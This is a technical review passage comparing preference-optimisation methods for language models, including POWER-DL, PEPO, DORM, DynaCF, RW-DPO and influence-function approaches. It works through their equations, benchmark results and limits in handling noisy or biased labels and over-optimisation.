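Dynamic labels are meant to prevent Type II failures by keeping the policy's preferences near their starting values wherever comparisons are rare. Let $d$ be the difference between the scores of two responses, $n$ the share of all comparisons that involve this pair, and $p$ the share of those that the first response wins, with $p$ above one half. A label $l_t$ sets how far training trusts the record at step $t$: a value of 1 keeps the recorded labels and 0 reverses them. The win rate that training aims for is then $q_t = p\,l_t + (1-p)(1-l_t)$, and one gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ gives

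$$d_{t+1} = d_t + \alpha n\,\big(q_t - \sigma(d_t)\big).$$

The gradient is zero when the target equals the model's prediction $\sigma(d_t)$. Solving for the label gives what Rashidinejad and Tian call the stationary label, and the method moves the actual label a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards it at each step:

$$\bar l_t = \frac{\sigma(d_t) - (1-p)}{2p-1}, \qquad l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,l_t + \gamma\,\bar l_t, \qquad l_0 = 1.$$

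The target's update is $q_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,q_t + \gamma\,\sigma(d_t)$. The prediction moves towards the target at a speed set by $\alpha n$, while the target moves towards the prediction at a speed set by $\gamma$. For a common pair, the prediction therefore moves further than the target, but for a rare pair, the target moves to meet the prediction before the prediction has changed much.

With small steps, $\gamma d + \alpha n q$ stays constant throughout training. The score difference can therefore never move by more than $\alpha n/\gamma$, and it settles where

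$$d - d_0 = \frac{\alpha n}{\gamma}\,\big(p - \sigma(d)\big).$$

Suppose the first response wins 73% of its comparisons and the model starts at 50%.

| $\alpha n/\gamma$ | Final predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 54.6% |
| 10 | 66.3% |
| 100 | 72.2% |

According to Rashidinejad and Tian's theorem on these equations, the prediction for well-covered pairs approaches the observed win rate exponentially fast. This can hold only for limited training time, because the prediction eventually settles below 73% unless $\gamma$ is zero. The protection does work for rare pairs. In the Type II example, the model initially predicts a 26.9% chance that C would lose to A. At a ratio of 0.01, C's single loss raises this to only 27.0%.

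Dynamic labels keep the policy near the reference model it started from, whether that model is good or bad, so they suit cases where the reference model is better than the thin parts of the data. POWER's supervised term suits cases where the reference model is worse. Rashidinejad and Tian use the settings $\eta$ and $\gamma$ to balance the two, but they do not prove a guarantee for the combined method.

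### Language data, where almost every pair occurs once

In the theory, data are thin where a pair of responses has been compared only a few times, but in a typical preference dataset almost every pair occurs only once. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore set $p$ to the single recorded label. The stationary label becomes the model's predicted probability that the chosen response wins, and $n$ is $1/N$ for every pair, so the counts can no longer be used to tell which labels to trust less.

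The method then acts as a weight on each pair that declines during training. An ordinary label pulls on the margin in proportion to $1-\sigma(m)$, and a dynamic label in proportion to $l_t - \sigma(m)$. If the prediction stays the same, each update multiplies the dynamic label's pull by $1-\gamma$. The main HelpSteer2 run used $\gamma = 0.1$ and five passes through the data. Assuming one update per pass, a pair's weight would be 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and 0.66. The weights are the same for every pair, and their decline resembles a falling learning rate.

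Differences between pairs can still arise because the pairs share the network's parameters. Training on many similar pairs moves all their predictions quickly, before the labels weaken. An unusual pair depends mostly on its own gradient, which fades before the model can memorise it. This effect is a plausible substitute for counting, but the theorem does not cover it, and it may be small with only two to five passes. It also makes dynamic labels similar to methods for noisy labels, which also assess a label by how readily the model learns it.

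The published pseudocode differs from the theory in two ways that would affect a reimplementation. It starts the labels at 0, which would reverse them, and it leaves $\beta$ out of the prediction that the labels move towards. With $\beta = 10$ and a length-normalised difference of 0.2, the model's prediction is 88% in the loss, but the label would move towards 55%.

### What each part adds on benchmarks

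Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on Llama 3 8B in four settings. The "base" settings used existing pairs written by other models, with about 7,000 from the human-rated HelpSteer2 dataset and 61,000 from UltraFeedback. In the "instruct" settings, Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote several responses to each prompt, and ArmoRM picked the best and the worst. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as of December 2024.

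| Training | HelpSteer2, base | HelpSteer2, instruct | UltraFeedback, base | UltraFeedback, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 33.4 | 4.8 | 33.4 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 40.9 | 22.5 | 44.2 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 | 39.9 | 19.1 | 46.0 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 43.2 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 43.5 | 23.7 | 46.9 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 47.2 | 27.0 | 49.0 |

Dynamic labels add 2.0 to 3.6 points, the difference between the last two rows. With Mistral 7B, they add 0.1 to 4.4 points in all four settings. No other part of the method gives as consistent a gain, but on HelpSteer2 with the base model, dynamic labels account for only 2 of the 13 points by which POWER-DL beats DPO.

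Much of the remainder probably comes from length normalisation and dropping the reference model, which SimPO already does. SimPO beats DPO by 6.8 points in that setting and by about 2 in the next two, but loses by 1 in the last. POWER adds the supervised term and replaces SimPO's fixed margin with a small length-based one. Its lead over SimPO in the four settings, in the same order, is 4.2, 0.3, −0.7 and 3.7 points, so the benefit of these changes is uneven.

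The supervised term is also very weak in these runs. At a margin of zero, the gradient on the chosen response's average log-probability has magnitude $\beta/2$ from the preference part of the loss and $\eta\beta$ from the supervised part. With $\eta = 0.001$, the first is 500 times the second, and they become equal only at a margin of about 6.9. Adding a supervised term to DPO lowered the win rate in three of the four settings. Rashidinejad and Tian cite their sweep of $\eta$ as evidence that the term contributes, but they also describe the results as robust to the value of $\eta$.

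The way they tuned each method adds some uncertainty. They chose its settings by how well the trained model ranked validation pairs, but ranking accuracy was a poor guide to quality in the runs by Rafailov and colleagues.

### Whether higher win rates mean less reward hacking

A higher win rate means that GPT-4, the judge in these benchmarks, chose the answers more often. GPT-4's judgments are a proxy for human preference, and they may favor the same features that a policy learns to exploit. On HelpSteer2 with the base model, the win rate without length control rose from 19.3% for SimPO to 30.0% for POWER, a much larger increase than in the length-controlled rate. This suggests that POWER's answers were longer, despite weights intended to discourage length.

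The paper's sample answers show how hard quality can be to judge. When asked how many horses appear in a riddle about two named racehorses, the initial model answered two. The POWER-DL model answered that there could be anywhere from two to many, because other horses might have run in the races. Rashidinejad and Tian present this as deeper reasoning, but a user might reasonably prefer the simpler answer.

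Tests with known correct answers avoid the judge. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gave these results on HelpSteer2 with the base model:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 8.0 | 37.1 |
| DPO | 18.5 | 32.5 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 23.4 |
| IPO | 20.1 | 43.8 |
| DPO+SFT | 18.3 | 42.1 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 35.3 |
| POWER-DL | 31.5 | 36.5 |

SimPO tripled the win rate but cut the model's accuracy in mathematics by more than a third, so relying on the judge alone is risky. POWER-DL avoided most of that loss, though IPO and DPO+SFT improved accuracy in mathematics. A loss of mathematical skill may also come from ordinary forgetting rather than reward hacking.

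The corresponding results for UltraFeedback are unreliable. For the base model, POWER-DL and a rival method, ROPO, have identical scores on all eight tests, and DPO and SimPO match on seven. At least some of these rows were probably copied by mistake. The paper's largest reported gains on such tests, including 12.8 points on truthfulness, come from this POWER-DL row.

A direct test would vary how often the data cover certain responses and count how often the policy adopts a poor response or abandons a good one. The benchmarks don't vary coverage or count these errors, but they include a run with three rounds of training on newly generated responses. In that run, DPO's win rate levelled off at 42.4%, while POWER-DL's reached 46.6% and was still rising. Neither win rate fell, so even this run shows no over-optimisation for POWER-DL to prevent.

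### Pessimism without knowing where the data came from

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a later method that tracks quality more closely during training. PEPO gets its pessimism from disagreement among several models. It splits the preference pairs into $K$ separate subsets and trains a small DPO-style adapter on each, shifting the loss slightly to make the margins more conservative. When generating text, PEPO scores each possible response by the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, after correcting for each model's overall level, and rescales the scores to sum to one.

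In the Type I example, C's lucky win falls into one subset, so only one model learns to favour C. The other models have no label about C, so taking the minimum discards the first model's preference for it. In the Type II example, taking the minimum is counterproductive, because one model that has learned to avoid C is enough to suppress it. PEPO therefore addresses Type I, as POWER does, but not Type II.

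Its guarantee depends on a simpler measure of coverage. For a comparison policy $\pi^*$ and the unknown distribution $\pi_{\text{data}}$ that produced the responses, the coefficient for one prompt is

$$C^* = \sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y)}.$$

A policy that always gives the same response has a coefficient of 2 if that response makes up half the data, and 1,000 if it makes up a thousandth. The number of comparisons PEPO needs grows with the coefficient of the policy it has to match, whereas known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy.

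Earlier pessimistic methods make stronger assumptions about the data but apply to more kinds of model:

| Method | What the guarantee assumes about the responses | Models it covers |
|---|---|---|
| χPO | they come from the reference model | general policy classes |
| DPO+SFT | they cover a known baseline policy | general but convex classes |
| POWER | they cover the target policy relative to a baseline | general reward classes that contain the true reward |
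| PEPO | they cover the target policy | finite lists of prompts and responses, learned separately |

Barla and colleagues argue that using the chosen responses as the baseline, as DPO+SFT does, amounts to knowing the data distribution. They do not cite POWER, which uses the same baseline. Their objection matters little in practice, because the supervised term needs only the chosen responses, not their probabilities under the models that wrote them.

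PEPO's restriction to finite lists is more serious for language. The method's error bound grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. The bound also assumes that repeated comparisons are spread evenly over the subsets, although most real pairs never repeat. Even for one prompt with three responses, the theorem requires 19 models at 95% confidence, while the experiments used two or three.

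A small simulation supports the claim about unknown data. Of three options, the best made up 93% of the data. When the reference model had the same distribution, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO. When the reference model put 99.95% of its probability on a poor option, PEPO still found the best option, but χPO failed because it penalized that option when the reference model gave it little probability.

On UltraFeedback, Barla and colleagues measured win rates against the initial model after each pass through the data. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then fell sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. At each method's best pass, the win rate on Llama 3.1 8B was 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO+SFT. On Mistral 7B, the rates were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. An AI judge decides the winner, but these curves do track over-optimisation. Barla and colleagues also found that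 stopping DPO at its lowest validation loss selected a poor checkpoint. Stopping by win rate would work better, but it requires generating and judging responses during training.

PEPO also has practical drawbacks. Every model in the ensemble must run during generation. The large experiments applied the minimum token by token, an approximation that the theorem does not cover. The result is a sampling procedure rather than a single trained model, so it cannot serve as the starting point for further training.

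## Recomputing weights while the model trains

RDO and Margin Adaptive DPO calculate each pair's weight only once, from a finished reward model. But the harm a pair does can depend on what the model has already learned. For example, an answer may be preferred for its content but also be neatly formatted. Training on that pair does no harm to a model that ignores formatting, but it strengthens the bias of a model that relies on formatting.

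DORM, DynaCF and Reliability-Weighted DPO revise the weights on preference pairs during training. Each uses other evidence about a pair to estimate whether its label is reliable. DORM uses a separate set of trusted ratings, DynaCF uses edited copies of the responses, and Reliability-Weighted DPO uses the model's own predictions. Using the model's predictions takes almost no extra work, but a biased model may then give less weight to the labels that would correct its bias.

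### DORM: learning weights from validation data

The reward model that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, train predicts ratings of single responses, so their weights multiply the prediction error on each response and not a Bradley-Terry loss. They start from the weight

$$w_i^0 = \exp(u_i - \gamma q_i).$$

The uncertainty $u_i$ is the variance of the scores the model gives the response over several passes with dropout switched on. The disagreement $q_i$ is the distance between the recorded rating and the average score, divided by the range of the scores. High uncertainty suggests that the model has something to learn from the example, and high disagreement suggests that the rating is wrong.

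Zhang and colleagues compared 1,000 close calls with 1,000 examples whose ratings they had corrupted. The close calls averaged 0.23 for uncertainty and 0.34 for disagreement, and the corrupted examples averaged 0.14 and 0.62. With $\gamma = 1$, these averages give a weight of 0.90 for the close calls and 0.62 for the corrupted examples. Most of the difference comes from the disagreement term.

DORM then adjusts the weights to improve performance on a validation set, which makes the optimisation problem a nested one:

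$$\min_w\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(w)\big) + \beta\sum_i (w_i - w_i^0)^2, \qquad \theta^*(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

The inner problem trains a reward model on the weighted examples, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. The outer problem looks for weights that make this reward model accurate on the validation set without moving far from their starting values. Solving it literally would mean training a new reward model after every change to the weights. DORM instead trains two copies side by side and repeats these steps:

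1. Update an auxiliary copy, $\theta'$, on a batch of weighted training examples.
2. Update the main copy, $\theta$, on weighted training examples and validation examples together.
3. Change each weight according to the difference between the two copies' losses:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,\Big[\alpha\big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta')\big) + 2\beta\,(w_i - w_i^0)\Big].$$

Only the main copy learns from the validation examples. A training example gains weight if the main copy has a lower loss on it than the auxiliary copy, because learning from the validation set also helped with that example. If the main copy has a higher loss, the example conflicts with the validation set and loses weight.

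With 50,000 training examples and 3,500 validation examples, a 12-billion-parameter model reached these averages on the first RewardBench:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No weights | 85.3% |
| Starting weights only | 86.4% |
| Validation-based updates only | 89.1% |
| Both | 90.2% |

The runs in the first two rows used the validation examples as extra training data, so the gain does not come from more data alone. The updates lengthened each pass through the data from about 2.4 to 3.5 hours.

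The weights are much coarser than the equations suggest, because Zhang and colleagues saved computation by giving every example in a dataset the same weight. This left only five weights to learn. During training, the weight of HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, and that of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. They interpret the fall as a sign of noisy data. But OffsetBias is meant to correct common biases in models that judge responses, so its weight could also have fallen because it conflicts with the validation set, if the other datasets share those biases. A validation set specifies indirectly what the reward model should learn. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues instead compute weights from a target change in the model's behaviour.

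When Zhang and colleagues reversed 10,000 of the 50,000 training labels in a separate test with a 3-billion-parameter model, DORM's lead over unweighted training grew from 2.7 to 3.6 points. A single weight per dataset cannot separate reversed labels from correct ones within that dataset, so this modest increase is little evidence that DORM can find individual errors.

They also used the reward model to train a policy. DORM labelled about 40,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and a Mistral 7B model was trained on them with DPO. An independent reward model rated this policy's answers higher than those of a policy trained on the unweighted reward model's labels 61.2% of the time, and higher than those of a policy trained on ArmoRM's labels 53.2% of the time. The experiment is a weak test of reward hacking because the responses in the pairs were fixed in advance, so the policy could not search for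 new ones that DORM overrates.

### DynaCF: editing the chosen response

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reweights preference pairs without trusted labels. It changes surface features of the chosen response and measures how much the reward margin changes. If removing headings or filler sentences changes the margin a lot, the model probably relies on them, and the method gives the pair less weight.

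Simple rules produce the edits before training begins. For ordinary conversation, they remove Markdown, neutralise flattering or overconfident phrases, delete repetition, and shorten the chosen response if it is much longer than the rejected one. The rules for mathematics and code are stricter and must preserve every number. An edit must also keep at least 55% of the original tokens in conversation and 85% in mathematics. A pair with no valid edit keeps its full weight.

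Let $m$ be the current margin and $m_k$ the margin after edit $k$, with the rejected response unchanged. With $K$ valid edits, the sensitivity score is

$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K |m - m_k| + \mu\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K \mathbb{1}[m_k < 0],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[m_k<0]$ equals 1 if the edited response scores below the rejected one, and $\mu$ sets the penalty for this. The weight on the pair's Bradley-Terry loss is

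$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - \gamma s),$$

with $\gamma = 1$ in the main experiments.

Suppose the reward model scores a chosen answer above the rejected one by a margin of 0.6. Removing the chosen answer's bullet points reduces the margin to 0.3, and removing its closing summary instead reduces it to −0.1. The margin changes by 0.3 and 0.7, or 0.5 on average, and one of the two edits makes it negative. If $\mu = 0.5$, the pair's score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$ and its weight is 0.25. A pair whose margin falls from 2 to only 1.9 and 1.8 has a score of 0.15 and a weight of 0.85.

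Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 reward models on HelpSteer3, a human-labelled dataset, and tested them on RM-Bench, whose Hard split sets content against style.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no weights | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 | 69.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 | 73.1 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no weights | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 | 72.2 | 67.9 |
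| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 | 74.2 | 68.0 |

The rise on Normal is encouraging because style does not help there. The Easy scores also barely changed, so DynaCF did more than replace a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. But 50.0 on Hard is still chance level, and the larger model gained almost nothing on RewardBench 2. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy against either reward model, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

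### Why the timing matters

The most informative DynaCF experiment varies how often training recomputes the weights. These are the RM-Bench results for Qwen3-4B:

| When DynaCF computes the weights | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 41.3 | 69.0 |
| Once, before training | 38.5 | 66.4 |
| Once, after the warm-up | 40.2 | 67.7 |
| Every 20% of training | 44.1 | 70.6 |
| Every 5% of training | 48.4 | 72.6 |
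| At every step | 50.0 | 73.1 |

(The warm-up is the first 5% of training, when every pair counts equally.)

Weights computed from an untrained model worked worse than using no weights. Liu and colleagues explain that such a model has not yet learned to rely on any surface feature, so its sensitivity scores pick out the wrong pairs.

The earlier reward model that uses only length illustrates this. The longer response won 60 of its 100 pairs, and ordinary training gives a length bonus $\theta$ of 0.41. Suppose DynaCF's edit trims each longer winner to the length of its rival. The margin falls from $\theta$ to zero, so the pair's weight is $1-\theta$. In the other 40 pairs the winner is already shorter, so the edit leaves it unchanged and the pair keeps its full weight.

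Before training, $\theta$ is zero, so every weight is 1 and the bias develops as usual. If the weights are set once $\theta$ has reached 0.41 and then stay fixed, the 60 pairs count for 0.59 each, and refitting overshoots to −0.11. With constant recomputation, $\theta$ settles where

$$\theta = \log\frac{60\,(1-\theta)}{40},$$

which is about 0.19. This halves the bias but does not remove it, because the weights return to 1 as the bias shrinks.

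None of the runs in the ablation computed weights once from a finished reward model, as Margin Adaptive DPO does, so the ablation is not evidence against that approach. More frequent updates may also help because reward margins usually grow during training, and the shifts that edits cause grow with them. If every score doubles, the pair with a weight of 0.25 drops to the floor of 0.1, even though the ranking of the responses stays the same. The weights may therefore act partly like a falling learning rate. Shuffling the current weights among the pairs at each step would test this, but Liu and colleagues report no such run.

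### Reliability-Weighted DPO: discounting contradicted labels

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use neither trusted labels nor edits. Their method, RW-DPO, reduces the influence of a label if the policy's implicit margin strongly contradicts it. The weight $w$ is the probability that the label reports the true preference and not its opposite. If the policy gives the recorded label a probability of $p$, the loss on the pair becomes

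$$-\log\big[w\,p + (1-w)(1-p)\big].$$

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. Unlike a weight that multiplies the loss, the value that removes a pair's influence is one half. The pair pulls on the margin with strength

$$\frac{(2w-1)\,p\,(1-p)}{w\,p+(1-w)(1-p)}.$$

For a label with $p = 0.3$, the pull is 0.70 at full weight but only 0.09 at $w = 0.6$, so a seemingly modest reduction in weight removes nearly all of the pair's effect on training.

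With a free weight for every pair, the method could explain away any label, so it adds a penalty on $-\log w$. The penalty keeps the weight at exactly 1 if the policy agrees with the label or contradicts it only mildly. It also levels off at very low weights, so some settings allow a full reversal. Training then follows a loop:

1. Fit the policy with ordinary DPO, giving every pair a weight of 1.
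2. Compute each pair's implicit margin and divide it by the spread of all the margins.
3. Lower the weight of each pair whose standardised margin is below a cutoff, $-c$.
4. Continue training with the new weights, then return to step 2.

The language model experiments used $c = 0.85$. Under the update formula, a standardised margin of −0.5 leaves the weight at 1, while margins of −2 and −4 eventually give weights of about 0.64 and 0.55. No weight can fall below 0.54 at this setting, so the reweighting never reverses a label. To avoid repeated full fits, Luo and colleagues used plain DPO for the first 7% of the updates, then recomputed the weights for each batch when training reached it.

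The loop would be unstable without standardisation. Margins widen as the policy trains, and discounting the labels that oppose them widens them further. A pair with a margin of −0.5 is above a fixed cutoff of −0.85, but if all the margins doubled, it would fall below the cutoff with no new evidence against its label. Dividing the margins by their spread prevents this, because the spread would double too. Luo and colleagues base the spread on the median distance from the median margin, so a few extreme pairs have little effect on it.

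They do not subtract the average margin, so a negative value always means that the policy contradicts the label. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) does subtract it, and divides the loss on each pair among three possibilities: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the responses are tied. If the average margin is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets a negative standardised value, which counts as evidence against its label even though the policy agrees with the label.

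### What RW-DPO's results can explain

Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs and reversed some of the labels at random. A separate reward model compared the answers with those of DPO trained on the original labels. These are the win rates after two passes through the data, averaged over three seeds:

| Training | 0% reversed | 10% | 20% | 30% |
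|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| rDPO, given the true share | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

RW-DPO did better with 30% of the labels reversed than DPO did with none, but finding the reversed labels can explain only part of this. RW-DPO lowered the weights of only 30% to 31% of the pairs with reversed labels, and it also lowered the weights of 11% to 13% of the correctly labeled pairs. When a tenth of the labels were reversed, about three quarters of the pairs that lost weight had correct labels. PLC-DPO performed as well as RW-DPO, even though its corrections were no more likely than chance to fall on reversed labels.

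A plausible explanation is that both methods reduce the influence of contradicted pairs, whether or not their labels are right, which lets the policy move further in the direction it has already learned. DPO may have just needed more training. On the original labels, its win rate rose from 37.8% after one pass to 50.0% after two. Cho and colleagues offer some evidence against this explanation. In their tests, a version of DPO that only rescaled the margins averaged 51.2%, compared with 59.0% for the full PLC-DPO.

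A single label also carries limited information because honest annotators sometimes choose the worse response. Luo and colleagues prove that, if reversed and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, any test for a reversed label is wrong at least 27% of the time on a pair with a true margin of 1, and at least 5% of the time at a margin of 3. Identifying every reversed label requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs. For this dataset, that logarithm is 9.9.

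RW-DPO trains the policy directly, so there is no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. The experiments cover only two passes and do not measure how quality changes as the policy moves further from the reference model, so they do not test over-optimisation.

### Correcting for noise with a single setting

A method from July 2026 gets a similar effect without storing any weights. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, assume that a share $\eta$ of the labels is reversed and change the loss on a margin $m$ to

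$$-\log\frac{e^m + a}{e^m + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

The same loss works for reward models and for DPO. Dividing its gradient by that of the ordinary loss gives an implied pair weight of $(1-a)\,e^m/(e^m+a)$. With $\eta = 0.2$, this weight is 0.74 at a margin of 3, 0.60 at zero and 0.12 at −3. The loss therefore gives less weight to contradicted labels, as RW-DPO does, and the weight updates automatically as the margin changes.

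Wang and colleagues prove that setting $\eta$ too high does no harm, but they assume that one response in each pair is truly better. If 73% of people prefer A and $\eta$ is 0.3, the loss treats the other 27% as mistakes and pushes the margin towards infinity.

They tested their reward models by picking the best of 20 responses and having GPT-5 judge the results. On TL;DR with 40% of the labels reversed, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's selections beat its default answers 77.5% of the time, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary reward model. This test optimises against the corrected reward model, but best-of-20 sampling shifts the output distribution by only about 2 nats, which is usually too little to reveal over-optimisation.

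### When a biased model judges its own data

Discounting contradicted labels can strengthen a bias, as Margin Adaptive DPO's weights did in the length example. The loss from *Unbiased Alignment* has the same effect. With $\eta = 0.2$, its noise correction raises the longer response's win rate from 60% to 67% and the length bonus from 0.41 to 0.69. With $\eta = 0.4$, the bonus grows without limit. DynaCF lowers the bonus to 0.19 on the same data because it discounts the 60 pairs that agree with the bias.

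Whether such a correction helps therefore depends on why the model and the label disagree. Randomly flipped labels are the easier case because they do not favour any particular feature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that neural networks tolerate much random error but learn errors that consistently favour certain cues. A related problem arises in reinforcement learning when a model is rewarded for agreement among its own answers. According to *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025), stronger consensus on a wrong answer then makes the reward less accurate.

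Luo and colleagues ran a direct test in a simulation where the true preference is known. They reversed labels more often when an irrelevant feature was high, so that DPO learned to reward the wrong thing. The table gives the angle between the learned and true preferences, where zero is a perfect match.

| Share of labels reversed | DPO | RW-DPO | Training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16° | 14° | 9° |
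| 20% | 24° | 22° | 9° |
| 30% | 37° | 36° | 9° |
| 40% | 58° | 59° | 9° |

RW-DPO helped a little when DPO was slightly wrong but not when it was badly wrong, even with settings chosen on clean validation data. This fits a limitation that Luo and colleagues acknowledge. Their guarantee requires the initial fit to point in the right direction, and if a minority of consistently wrong labels has pulled the fit away from that direction, RW-DPO stays near the wrong answer.

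On language data, RW-DPO also ranked held-out pairs less accurately than DPO (62.4% versus 64.7% after one pass on the original labels). This is consistent with RW-DPO discarding useful labels, although ranking accuracy did not track answer quality in these experiments.

PLC-DPO waits until the policy has trained for a while before correcting labels, and then applies corrections mainly where one of the three possibilities is clearly the most likely. Without these two safeguards, its average win rate against DPO fell from 59.0% to 48.9%, so correcting labels too early was slightly worse than not correcting them. Cho and colleagues also checked PLC-DPO against an independent reward model. In comparisons between a pair whose label disagreed with that model and a pair whose label agreed, PLC-DPO gave the first pair the higher probability of reversal 78% of the time. This result is reassuring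 only if the two models do not share a bias, and they concede that errors common to the policy and its reference model may remain.

DORM's starting weights carry the same risk because they penalise disagreement with the model, but DORM can correct them using its validation set. If the validation labels also favour longer answers, however, DORM will give more weight to the data that teach this preference.

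DynaCF has the strongest safeguard against surface biases, because its edits test features that its designers chose in advance. It also never lowers a weight below 0.1, so no label disappears. However, its formula can reinforce the model's own errors, because the penalty $\mu$ applies whenever the edited response scores below the rejected one, even if the original did too. If the model wrongly gives a good answer a margin of −1 and no edit changes its score, the pair shows no sensitivity to style, but with $\mu = 0.5$ it still loses half its weight. Applying the penalty only when an edit turns a positive margin negative would fix this.

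## Computing weights from a desired change in the reward model

DynaCF can counter only the surface features for which its designers wrote editing rules. Patterning, which Wang and colleagues apply in *Patterning in Practice*, needs only a benchmark on which the bias shows up as a loss. It estimates how each training pair affects the loss on each part of the benchmark. Users then choose how those losses should change, and patterning computes a weight for each pair intended to produce those changes. Finally, they retrain the reward model with these weights.

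### Learning what a pair does from nearby models

The direct way to measure a pair's effect is to leave it out, retrain and compare. For the dataset used here, that would take 74,508 training runs. Patterning uses one trained reward model and a few hundred slightly altered versions of it. The versions come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which continues training from the finished parameters $w^*$ but adds random noise to every step and pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$. Run for long enough, it should visit a version $w$ with probability proportional to

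$$\exp\!\Big(-n\beta\,L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w-w^*\|^2\Big),$$

where $L_n$ is the average loss on the $n$ training pairs, $\beta$ sets how strongly low loss counts, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the pull. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty.) The versions all fit the training data fairly well, but they differ in which pairs they fit best and in how they do on the benchmark.

Suppose that four versions have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 on one training pair, and losses of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on the Hard split of RM-Bench. The better a version fits the pair, the worse it does on Hard, which suggests that the pair teaches something harmful there. The covariance between the two lists is −0.025. Patterning reverses the sign and calls the result the susceptibility of the Hard loss to that pair. In general, for a benchmark loss $\phi$ and a pair with loss $\ell_j$,

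$$\chi_j(\phi) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\ \ell_j(w) - L_n(w)\big].$$

A positive susceptibility means that more weight on the pair would raise the benchmark loss.

A covariance can predict the effect of a weight because the weight changes how probable each version is. Raising a pair's weight from 1 to $1+\delta$ multiplies the probability of version $w$ by $e^{-\beta\delta\ell_j(w)}$, before rescaling. Versions that fit the pair badly become less probable, and the average of $\phi$ moves by $-\beta\delta\operatorname{Cov}[\phi,\ell_j]$ when $\delta$ is small. Elliott and Murfet (2026) derive this result in *Susceptibilities and Patterning* and explain that they subtract $L_n$ because the added weight is taken from the other pairs to keep the total fixed.

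The formula describes the average over nearby versions, not the outcome of a new training run. Wang and Murfet (2026) acknowledge in *Patterning* that connecting the two depends on ordinary training finding the solutions favoured by the probability distribution used for the average. They describe this as a hypothesis with some support.

### The older approach: influence functions

Statisticians have long estimated the effect of a training example with influence functions, which use the curvature of the loss. If $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, a small increase in the weight on pair $j$ changes a validation loss $f$ in proportion to

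$$-\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_j.$$

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied this to a reward model built on Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and changed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. They then scored every pair by its influence on a validation set in which the chosen responses were both helpful and short. The scores detected the altered labels better than GPT-4o and several outlier detectors did. They also worked in a similar test with flattering responses. When the method was applied to the original labels, human annotators judged 47 of 100 flagged pairs to be mislabelled.

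As with DORM, a validation set that shares a bias with the training data would hide that bias. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises influence scores for DPO pairs because they are computed as if the validation set were an infallible guide to generalisation.

Deleting pairs scored as harmful has so far helped little. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 short summary pairs and removed the most harmful tenth. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A score that takes less compute, because it compares only gradients and ignores curvature, identified harmful pairs about as well as random selection.

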